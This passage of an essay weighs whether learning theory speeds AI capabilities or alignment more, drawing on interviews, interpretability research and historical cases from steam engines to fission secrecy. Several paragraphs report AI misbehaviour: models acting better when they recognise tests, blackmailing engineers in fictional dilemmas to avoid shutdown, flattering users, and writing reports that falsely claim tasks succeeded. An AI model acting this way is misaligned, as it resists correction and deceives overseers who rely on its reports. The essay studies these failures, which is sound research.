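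Potts says he still has no success story for safety. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. Its developers noticed this from its behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the network. Interpretability has since been of modest use for safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more often. That gave them a reason to trust its good behaviour in tests a little less.

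## Whether capabilities or alignment is waiting for theory

The researchers who took H3 as a warning assumed that a general insight into neural networks would help capabilities more than alignment. That depends partly on what limits progress in each. A new theory could help engineers improve AI again if they are stuck, but it may only save them time and money if they can keep making progress without understanding why their methods work.

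In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with the University of Melbourne mathematician, Filan (2024) distinguished four cases, in which capabilities, alignment, both or neither are blocked. A field is blocked if it can reach its goal only through new theory, not through more engineering with existing ideas. For capabilities, the goal is AI powerful enough to be dangerous. For alignment, it is a way to make such AI do what people intend.

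| | Alignment is blocked | Alignment is not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are blocked | Depends on which field theory speeds up more | Theory does the most harm |
| Capabilities are not blocked | Theory is most valuable | Depends on which field theory speeds up more |

If only capabilities were blocked, Filan joked, one would want to erase linear algebra from the world.

Murfet leaned towards the view that only alignment is waiting for theory. He said that capabilities progress had needed "essentially no theory", while experiments had not helped alignment much. He had worked in deep areas of mathematics and with physicists, and thought nothing in deep learning had required such deep understanding. In his view, deep learning succeeded because it was fairly easy, so its success is no reason to expect the same people to succeed at alignment with the same methods.

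He had no systematic way of weighing the two effects, and warned that his answer might look foolish within six months, because a single theoretical advance can explain many experiments at once. He said he would reconsider if the large companies' experimental methods were making real progress on the core problems of alignment while capabilities seemed stuck, since theory might then be unnecessary for safety and exactly what was needed to advance capabilities. He would also reconsider if capabilities reached a plateau and theory seemed likely to play a critical part in ending it. In a separate online comment, Murfet wrote that theory is probably bad in expectation if engineering will stall before human-level AI, and otherwise may be "a risk that we have to take".

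### Whether capabilities need new theory

The history of training methods mostly supports Murfet on capabilities. Developers found those methods largely by trial and error, and the biggest single gain measured by Gundlach and colleagues came from the Transformer, which engineers designed. A 2016 post by Christiano, written before the Transformer existed, also supports this view. He thought it plausible that a large neural network with simple additions such as memory and attention, trained by some variant of reinforcement learning, could reach human-level thinking. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers the post a good description of AI in 2026 and expects even smaller changes between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones.

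Progress has also continued since Murfet's interview. An AI system produced OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. No new theory of learning is known to have led to these gains, although companies publish little about how they train their best models.

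Developers use methods with theoretical roots, such as muP and Muon, to make training cheaper. Without them, a company could have spent more or accepted less well-tuned models. Their use is evidence that theory speeds up capabilities progress, but hardly any evidence that progress would have stopped without it.

Murfet suggested that understanding scaling laws could let people improve the exponent itself, or produce the abilities of large models in smaller ones. Improving the exponent matters far more than any fixed reduction in compute. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, cutting the loss by 20 percent takes about 87 times as much compute, and halving it takes about a million times as much. With an exponent of −0.06, the same improvements would take about 41 times and 100,000 times as much. So even if capabilities aren't waiting for theory, a theory that improved the exponent would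 greatly speed them up.

### The learning mechanics programme

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of about this scope. They call it learning mechanics because they want it to resemble the branches of physics that deal with motion. It would start from the equations of training and predict averages and totals, such as a network's loss, without following every weight. They are optimistic because researchers can record every weight and gradient and repeat the run at will, which physicists can seldom do, so the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of data.

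Their evidence includes simple networks that theorists can solve exactly, the theory of infinitely wide networks that led to muP, and regularities that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They compare the theory of hyperparameters to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of the pipe. Engineers can use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though the turbulent flow itself is hard to calculate. Similarly, muP gives the right hyperparameter adjustments for a wider network without predicting what the network will learn.

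The practical aims are better performance for the same compute and data, faster training and much less tuning. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. They include calculating scaling exponents in advance and finding out whether developers can eliminate hyperparameters.

Simon and colleagues hope their work will improve safety by giving regulators clearer concepts and interpretability a firmer basis. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, or that a particular skill sits in a small part of the network. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues describe their subject as the physics of deep learning, interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality as its psychology, and they place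 the physics farthest from the psychology. This suggests that capabilities may well gain first if the programme goes as planned, because cheaper training would follow directly from the theory, while most of the safety benefit would have to come through interpretability.

Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have worked well only recently, that physicists and neuroscientists have since joined the search, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are far too complicated. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, and give as examples rules for hyperparameters and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

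One early reviewer found the case for the usefulness of learning mechanics weak. The reviewer argued that the theory had mostly explained known facts, and that researchers could have found muP, its best application, by experiment or rough calculation. The theory also doesn't try to work out what a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one. Days later, the reviewer took some of this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), after rereading work on infinitely wide and deep networks and finding parts of it more interesting than expected. If the original criticism is right, learning mechanics will do little for either safety or capabilities.

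### Why alignment might need theory

Trial and error requires someone to notice the errors. Developers can fix a model that lies in tests by training it on more examples of honesty, but they can't do this for a failure that appears only in situations nobody can stage. A model that behaves well because it is being watched is also hard to fix. Christiano worries that training which penalises bad behaviour may produce models that care only about avoiding the penalty. Such a model would behave well wherever its developers could catch it misbehaving, and further training would not remove the problem.

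Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 percent, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of such a system without it taking over. Most current research tries to influence how models generalise, to stop them doing harm, or to detect misalignment. He thinks the methods within each of the first two groups would tend to fail together, and that detecting misalignment doesn't by itself fix it.

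Murfet gives a statistical reason for the same worry, which he takes from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, help explain a huge range of examples, and a network may learn them more deeply than the behaviour that developers add through extra training. In unfamiliar situations, the added behaviour could fail while the deeper abilities remain.

Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, offer some support. In a two-layer network of this kind, under standard simplifying assumptions, the strength $a$ with which the network has learned a pattern grows as

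$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

where $s$ is the pattern's strength in the data. Starting from $a = 0.001$, the network takes 3.45 units of time to half-learn a pattern of strength 1, but only 0.46 units for one of strength 10. Strong patterns therefore come first. However, a pattern learned early need not be one that lasts, and Murfet says that theorists still have to develop measures of how well each part of a network would survive a change in its data.

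Evidence from real models is mixed but gives some cause for concern. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, training on documents about aligned AI gave much the same results as training on documents about misaligned AI.

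Even if alignment needs theory, researchers have to decide how much that theory should assume about future AI. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) argues that experiments on today's chatbots assume too much, and that the mathematics of idealised agents assumes too little to produce results. It recommends studying neural networks in general, because future systems will probably still be neural networks. A reader objected that an aligned network might one day design a completely different kind of successor, and that human values would have to survive that change too.

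### What trial and error has achieved

Experimental alignment has nevertheless worked better than this argument suggests. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test using fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but didn't help on separate audits. Training the models to give advice worked better and carried over to their own actions, which no theorem had predicted.

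In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This gives developers some influence over how a model generalises, although nobody can yet calculate the result in advance.

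AI systems can now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training, the stage at which the effect in OpenAI's experiment had faded.

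All three studies concern failures that researchers can already measure, so they are weaker evidence about the failures for which theory seems most necessary. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Christiano, by contrast, says that modern systems are not aligned with human intent. A reader of his post went further and doubted that there are any real alignment techniques that could break down. As far as this reader could tell, all models had recently carried out cyberattacks at similar rates, however much their developers had invested in alignment.

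Some leading interpretability teams have stopped waiting for a full understanding of neural networks. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help within about 18 months. One reason given is that models increasingly do reasoning that they don't write down, so developers need ways to look inside them now. A team could judge this work urgent and still believe that alignment will eventually need theory.

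### Putting numbers in the table

Suppose that a blocked field advances only when theory does, so a month's progress in theory brings it forward by a month. Let $q_A$ and $q_C$ be the probabilities that alignment and capabilities are blocked. An unblocked capabilities field also gains a little from theory, say $k$ months. Leaving out any help to unblocked alignment, each month of theory changes the expected safety margin by

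$$q_A - q_C - k\,(1-q_C)$$

months. Christiano's estimate suggests a $q_A$ of about 25 percent, if one assumes that replacements for existing methods would have to come from theory. With a $q_C$ of 10 percent, chosen only for illustration, the margin grows by 0.15 months when $k$ is zero. The gain disappears once $k$ reaches 0.17 months, or about five days. Believing that alignment is more likely to be blocked is therefore not enough to make theory good for safety. It also matters how much a theory speeds up capabilities that would have arrived anyway, which varies greatly from one topic to another.

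Christiano's organisation, ARC, wants to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train the network to avoid any bad behaviour predicted. At present, someone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem has to run it and count. ARC is betting that such behaviour has an explanation and that finding it is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds.

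He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks its work might cut the overall risk from 20 to 19.6 percent. He argues for starting now because once existing methods fail, people may have only months or years to find new ones, in the middle of a crisis. He also concedes that in the 70 to 80 percent of cases where existing methods could work, developers may still apply them badly, which new theory would not prevent.

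### Steam engines before thermodynamics

People on several sides of this debate compare AI with the steam engine. Simon and colleagues use the comparison to show that a technology can come before the science that explains it. Murfet adds that engineers could build trains without thermodynamics but probably needed it for rockets, and that the theory helped once engines became too big and complex for tinkering.

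The dates bear this out. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot's theory implies that no engine can turn more than a fraction

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 16 percent. Raising the steam to 200 °C lifts it to 34 percent. The theory thus gave engineers a direction for improvement, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed an engine that was far more efficient than the steam engines of the day.

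So the absence of a theory of deep learning is no reason to expect capabilities to stall soon. The comparison with steam engines gives less support to the idea that theory will make AI safe. Thermodynamics mainly made engines more powerful and economical. Boilers became safer largely through experiments, inspections and construction codes. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia deliberately burst boilers to learn why they failed, and Congress passed inspection laws in 1838 and 1852. If AI followed the same course, theory would help capabilities more than safety, which would depend largely on testing.

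The history of steam engines can't settle whether alignment is waiting for theory. The argument that alignment needs theory rests on failures that don't show up in tests or that leave no second chance. Steam engineers faced neither problem, because a boiler doesn't behave differently during an inspection, and after one exploded, they could improve the next.

A field that needs theory does not always gain from more theorists. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used sound physics to estimate the Sun's age at tens of millions of years. It is actually about 4.6 billion years old. Nobody knew about nuclear energy then, and better mathematics would not have revealed it. Alignment theory could likewise be missing a fact that only experiments can supply.

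### When AI systems write the theory

The four cases rest on the assumption that theory is scarce and that people produce it slowly. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, and they may soon produce learning theory in bulk. If a theoretical obstacle were blocking capabilities, AI systems might then remove it within months, so a human theorist who held back would delay dangerous AI by less. A human theorist's work on safety would also make less difference, but only if somebody asks AI systems to produce safety theory.

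Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect the main advances to come from scientists working with AI. They also argue that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated research could be harder for people to follow, for example if it relies on new mathematics.

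Proofs have an advantage here because a computer can check them. But a proof checker can't establish that a theorem's assumptions fit real networks, and much learning theory has been weak on this point. The convergence theorem for Adam had assumptions that didn't fit real networks, as well as a faulty proof. If proofs become easy to produce, people could end up with thousands of correct theorems and few ways to tell which ones matter.

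Reviewers can't simply leave that judgment to the systems that wrote the theorems. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems sometimes write reports that convince reviewers a task succeeded when it didn't, occasionally even when the reviewer is looking for that kind of cheating. Christiano expects AI to remain weak at conceptual research for a while and human attention to become the scarcest resource. ARC is nevertheless hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

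Research is also easier to automate when its results have a clear score. An AI system searching for a better optimizer can measure the loss after every attempt. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks for the same reason. In their study, starting ideas from human researchers did not improve the results. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a definition of honesty will still make sense for a superhuman system. Chan and colleagues think automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

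The companies that own the best models and most of the computers will choose most of the research questions. They have commercial reasons to study how to train models more cheaply, but need some other reason to study how a model might deceive its overseers. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much automation speeds up each kind of research, starting with evaluations and staff surveys. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on automation more broadly.

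## How far downstream effects can be foreseen

Anyone who chooses a research topic for its effects, whether a company, a funder or an AI system, has to guess what other people will do with the results. Most of the evidence on how often such guesses are right comes from outside machine learning. It suggests that most cited research ends up connected to some invention, but that people can seldom tell in advance which one.

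### From papers to patents

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones compared 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million research papers from 1945 to 2013. Patents have to cite the earlier work they build on, and papers cite each other, so Ahmadpoor and Jones could look for the shortest chain of citations between each paper and a patent. If a patent cites a paper, that paper is at distance 1. If no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, it is at distance 2, and so on.

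Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 percent could be linked to a later patent, usually through a chain of two to four citations. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) quotes Jones as saying he had not expected so many. Patents came an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links typically appeared within 20 years. Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other field in the study, though many mathematics papers had indirect links. Patents in computer science were among the most likely to cite research. Machine learning theory draws on both fields, so its papers probably fall between the two in how closely they are linked to patents.

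A chain of citations can connect a patent to a paper even if the invention didn't depend on that paper. Suppose ten later papers cite each paper, and patents directly cite one paper in a thousand, chosen at random. A paper is then within four citations of a patent if a patent cites the paper itself, any of the 10 papers that cite it, any of the 100 that cite those, or any of the 1,000 after that. If these 1,111 papers are all different, the probability of at least one such link is $1 - 0.999^{1111}$, or about 67 percent, even if no inventor used the original idea. Links of one or two citations are much better evidence that an invention depended on the paper.

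The study also misses longer delays for recent work, because a paper from 1995 had only 20 years to be linked to a patent. Patents are also a poor record of machine learning, since researchers published methods such as Adam and Muon openly and developers can use them without patenting anything.

Still, the study helps explain why authors have trouble foreseeing uses. Universities and nonprofits produced nearly 80 percent of the papers that patents cited directly, while companies held most of the patents, so the person who proves a result is often not the one who will use it. Even an author who knew that a paper had an 80 percent chance of leading to a patent would not know whether the invention would make anyone safer.

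### Two studies that worked backwards

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including missiles, mines and a transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that the systems' predecessors had lacked, then traced it to its origins. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes 710 research events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. About 61 percent were aimed at the needs of a specific system. Only a handful came from basic research with no intended application.

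The main finding of Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, published two years earlier, was that improvements on an older system came from combining many innovations, only 10 percent of which had existed when engineers designed that system. This suggested to many readers that basic research contributed little.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a rival study called TRACES. It traced the origins of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, as far back as the 1850s. For magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory, the history ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70 percent of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, done to understand something, about 20 percent were research for a particular application, and the rest were development.

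Much of the disagreement came from how far back each study looked. Hindsight covered only the period after the Second World War, or about 20 years. TRACES found that a large share of the curiosity-driven work was older than that:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research already done | Application-oriented research already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

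By a rough calculation, a 20-year window would reduce the share of non-mission research in TRACES from 70 percent to about half. Out of 100 events, it would keep 21 of the 70 non-mission research events, about 12 of the 20 application-oriented events, and probably nearly all of the 10 development events. Hindsight's share of non-mission research was close to zero, so the window explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

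The rest probably came from what the researchers counted. Hindsight looked for differences between a new system and its predecessor, so it left out any science that both relied on, including Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. TRACES gave its researchers more freedom to decide which events were non-mission. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Hindsight's 20-year window would miss much of the undirected work. Defenders of the window note that the number of events fell sharply towards its early edge, which suggests that a longer search would have found little. But Hindsight's own figures show that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem.

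Hindsight also contains direct evidence of poor foresight. The developers of at least three systems went ahead after being assured that they already had all the necessary science and technology, but the traces showed that these assurances were wrong. In one of the three, the Lance missile, about 41 percent of the research events took place after development had begun. The engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience.

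Experts in a field also could not reliably predict which work would succeed. The investigators looked at a sample of important scientific contributions and found that other researchers had known about the work but disagreed about its merit. In each case the successful scientist had to leave the group and find new funding. If specialists disagree about whether an approach will work, forecasts of its distant effects are unlikely to be much better.

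Because both studies started from successful technologies, neither can show how likely a new result is to find a use.

### Hardy's forecast and the stories of unexpected use

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy made the best-known forecast about the uses of pure mathematics. He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed "very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". Nuclear weapons appeared five years later, and in the 1970s number theory became the basis of modern cryptography. The forecast was still more reasonable than it now seems, because it held for more than 30 years for number theory, and physicists had discovered nuclear fission by experiment rather than by deriving it from relativity.

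Hardy's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. He thought that useful mathematics was mostly dull and that deep mathematics was mostly useless, so he judged a subject by its character rather than by how its theorems might be used in weapons. He was also wrong to claim that he had never done anything useful. Geneticists still use a result from his short 1908 paper on how inherited traits spread through a population.

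Peter Rowlett collected seven examples of such surprises in *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011). William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, in 1843. Physicists largely abandoned them, but about 150 years later programmers were using them to rotate objects in computer games. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, 61 years before Einstein used it in his general theory of relativity. Topology began with Leonhard Euler's puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg in 1735, and few people expected it to be useful until its applications multiplied in the 1990s. Rowlett concludes that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will have an application.

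Not all seven examples support this equally well. Joseph Fourier developed his series to study the flow of heat, so its use in engineering was hardly unplanned. Probability theory grew out of gamblers' questions about their chances of winning. Researchers were still only exploring possible applications of a 1996 paradox about combining two losing games into a winning one.

In another of the examples, the application came before the proof. In the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang built a modem whose signals formed a very dense arrangement of spheres in eight dimensions, which helped the receiver tell the signals apart despite noise. Nobody proved until 2016 that this arrangement is the densest possible, but the modem would have worked just as well if a denser one existed. Someone who waited for the proof before looking for applications would have noticed this one about 40 years late.

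Scientific American's *When Math(s) Turns Out To Be Useful* raises the more basic objection that a list of successes can't show whether most mathematical research ever finds a use. Rowlett could have written the same seven stories whether one theorem in a hundred was useful or one in a million, because the list leaves out theorems that led nowhere.

The same piece gives a partial reply, taken from a description of the research centre where Xerox developed the laser printer. Most of the centre's projects led nowhere, but the printer earned enough to pay for all of them. If most of the benefits of theory also come from a few results, funders can do well without knowing which theorem will succeed. But the harms may be concentrated too. One theorem that greatly sped up dangerous capabilities could outweigh hundreds of harmless ones, and a funder who relied on the average would have no warning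 of it.

### What machine learning researchers wrote about their own papers

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Authors who thought the question did not apply could say so, and some theorists did.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the statements from all the accepted papers, compared them by subject, country and type of institution, and recorded whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample closely and sorted the statements by features such as how specific and how certain they were. Both studies show what researchers thought worth writing down, but neither tested whether the researchers were right. That would require comparing the statements, years later, with what had happened.

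A statement that a paper has "no foreseeable consequences" would be hard to grade. A theorist might write it because the paper has none, because nobody could tell, or because the submission deadline left no time to consider the question. Few people would call the statement wrong if a use appeared 30 years later.

"HiPPO", a paper from the 2020 conference by Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues, showed how to compress the history of a signal into the coefficients of polynomials and update them as new data arrived. This work led through several further architectures to Mamba and the commercial models built on it. In 2020 an author could reasonably have predicted that better memory for long sequences would help many kinds of AI, but it would have been much harder to predict which architectures would follow or who would eventually use them. The broad prediction would still have been useful to someone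 weighing safety against capabilities, because it gives the likely direction of the effect.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Under its guidance, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application, such as the use of better image generators for disinformation, but need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help someone train such a generator faster. ICML, another major conference, has since required impact statements but offers a standard sentence for authors who see nothing they need to highlight.

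The exemption for generic algorithms is understandable, since without it every paper on optimization would carry the same warning. But it leaves out the main way theory has affected AI so far, which is by making training cheaper or better. Adam, muP and Chinchilla's rule all did this, and none of them has a particular harmful application. An author could follow the guidance exactly and never consider whether a result speeds up AI as a whole.

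### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI systems could shorten the time between a theorem and its use, and matrix multiplication is a test case. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that $n^{2.81}$ operations are enough to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. According to Maier, OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4 on 2 October. On 24 November it released the proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

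OpenAI's October proof showed that such fast methods exist but did not construct one. Shpilka (2026) published an explicit algorithm on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass followed three days later.

The central trick in Pass's version concerns polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial $A$ by each of $c+1$ others, $P_1, \dots, P_{c+1}$. We can instead multiply $A$ by the $c$ differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$, shift the results and add them up:

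$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1}A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^c AP_{c+1}$$

The middle terms cancel. If $c$ is large enough, $AP_1$ ends before $z^cAP_{c+1}$ begins, so we can read it off and then recover the other products one at a time. The gap between the two remaining terms has room for part of one more product. We therefore get $c+2$ results, one of them partial, from $c$ multiplications.

Each use of the trick saves little, and the inputs also become slightly longer. Repeating it in many variables builds up the saving, and the exponent can come as close as one likes to

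$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

For $c = 2$ this is 3, the same as for the schoolbook method. It falls to 2.367 for $c = 10$, just below the previous record, and to 2.261 for $c = 100$. But each step saves less with a larger $c$, so the algorithm needs more steps to reach the same saving.

This is why a better exponent may not save any time. Compared with the schoolbook method, an algorithm with exponent 9/4 cuts the number of operations by a factor of $n^{3/4}$ divided by the algorithm's constant factor. For matrices with 10,000 rows, $n^{3/4}$ is 1,000, so a constant of 1,000 would cancel the gain. With a constant of a trillion, the algorithm would break even only at $10^{16}$ rows. Such a matrix has $10^{32}$ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. Theorists analysed the methods behind earlier records to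 learn what was possible, and never ran those methods either.

The lower bound has just as little effect on engineers. Maier reports that, under this bound, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for every $n$. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million operations, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications. This leaves room for a 2,000-fold improvement, so the theorem gives nobody a reason to stop looking for a faster practical routine. Its immediate effect is on theory, because computer scientists state the running times of many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra in terms of the matrix multiplication exponent.

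Maier's forecast that practical computing won't change is more trustworthy than Hardy's, because it rests on a calculation that others can check. But the forecast covers only direct use of the result. The tricks in the proof could still be useful elsewhere, perhaps in other calculations with polynomials, and nobody has a comparable way to rule that out.

So far, AI has greatly shortened the time needed to find this theorem, but not the time needed to use it. That second wait may almost disappear when a result can be tested as soon as it is found. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent sped up a matrix routine used to train Gemini. The company could time each routine the agent tried, so finding an improvement and showing that it worked were nearly the same step. A more typical result has to wait until someone notices it, adapts it, tests it at scale and puts it into a product. If noticing and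 adapting take five years and the rest takes one, making the first two stages ten times faster cuts the total from six years to a year and a half, and speeding them up further could never bring it below one year.

Two cases are too few to measure a trend. Effects could also become harder to foresee if theoretical results are produced faster. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections to scientific papers, reported that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in early October. Maier notes that the company calls the collection "raw research data". A specialist who spent one working day on the consequences of each manuscript would need almost three years. AI systems could help with the reading, but nobody has shown that they are good at predicting how people will use a theorem.

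### What makes an effect easier to foresee

Effects were most predictable when there were few steps between a result and its use. A new optimizer can go straight into existing training code, which helps explain why Muon reached large models so quickly. Boosting, by contrast, took 11 years to produce a fast face detector. Each extra step requires someone to have another idea, and that person can take the work in a different direction.

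Downstream effects are also easier to foresee when the gain is easy to measure. Hoffmann and colleagues could calculate in advance how much better a smaller model trained on more data should be, then train Chinchilla to check. Yang and Hu had no such estimate for their 2020 theory of infinitely wide networks, and its practical value became clear only in later experiments.

The last feature is a user who is already looking for the result. Hindsight's investigators found that having a specific application in mind was not enough to predict whether people would use a piece of science. Use seemed to depend most on whether scientists knew which engineers needed the knowledge and whether those engineers knew who was working on it. But a ready user is not enough either, since every AI company would welcome matrix multiplication that took much less compute, and the new exponent doesn't provide it.

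These features come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they may look more reliable than they are. To test them fairly, researchers would take a random sample of new theory papers, ask people to estimate the probability of specific uses within about five years, then check every estimate, including those for papers that led nowhere. Without such a test, the features are better for ranking projects than for supplying numbers for a model of the safety margin.

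The effects of a theoretical result are easier to foresee when developers can try it at once, measure the gain and profit from it. A cheaper training method can meet all three conditions, with the gain visible in a loss curve. Theory meant for safety often fails to meet them. For example, the theorems on debate needed years of further work before anyone tried a related method on a large model, and there is still no agreed measure of whether a model would deceive its overseers. Someone who counts only the effects they can foresee will therefore tend to overlook benefits for safety. But a benefit that nobody can foresee may also never arrive, so the difficulty of foreseeing it is no reason to assume that it is large.

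## Publishing or withholding a theoretical result

Scientists sometimes foresee a dangerous use of an abstract result and have to decide whether to publish it. Physicists faced this decision over nuclear fission in 1939, cryptographers in the 1970s, and AI companies in 2026, when their models found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. The effect of secrecy depended largely on how soon somebody else would have found the same thing.

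### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had found an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea the next year and asked Britain's War Office to keep the patent secret. The War Office declined, but the navy agreed to do so in 1936. According to Physics Today (1976), his British colleagues suspected him of wanting to make money and found scientific secrecy "entirely alien".

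In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. The crucial question was how many neutrons each split atom released. If each fission releases $\nu$ neutrons, and each neutron has a probability $p$ of splitting another atom, then one fission leads to $\nu p$ more, and the reaction grows if

$$\nu p > 1$$

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who he guessed was also measuring how many neutrons each fission released, and suggested they might keep the results private. By March, teams at Columbia University had found that the number was about two. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold this result. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it but agreed to go along with the majority. Within days they learned that Joliot's group had already published its first result, and Fermi saw no point in waiting any longer.

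Szilard and his allies then proposed a general agreement to delay publication. Joliot refused, partly because the American press had already reported related work. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.4, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was, requiring $p$ to exceed only 29 percent instead of 42 percent. Two days later the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the military potential of the new physics.

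Secrecy worked better a year later, when war had made physicists more willing to cooperate. American journal editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication. In letters from 1946, the editor of *Physical Review* and other physicists discussed when to print the withheld papers (APS News, 2024).

In one of the withheld papers, written in May 1940, Louis Turner suggested turning ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Keeping the paper secret protected the idea for only about two months, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to the German army in July.

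A withheld measurement may have mattered more. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would probably work, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep the figure secret. The following January Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite's absorption and got too high a value, probably because his sample was impure. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. The American figure would have given the Germans a strong reason to check Bothe's. But some of them suspected impurities anyway, and the army may have preferred heavy water because very pure graphite was expensive. Secrecy therefore probably slowed the German project, but it is hard to say by how much.

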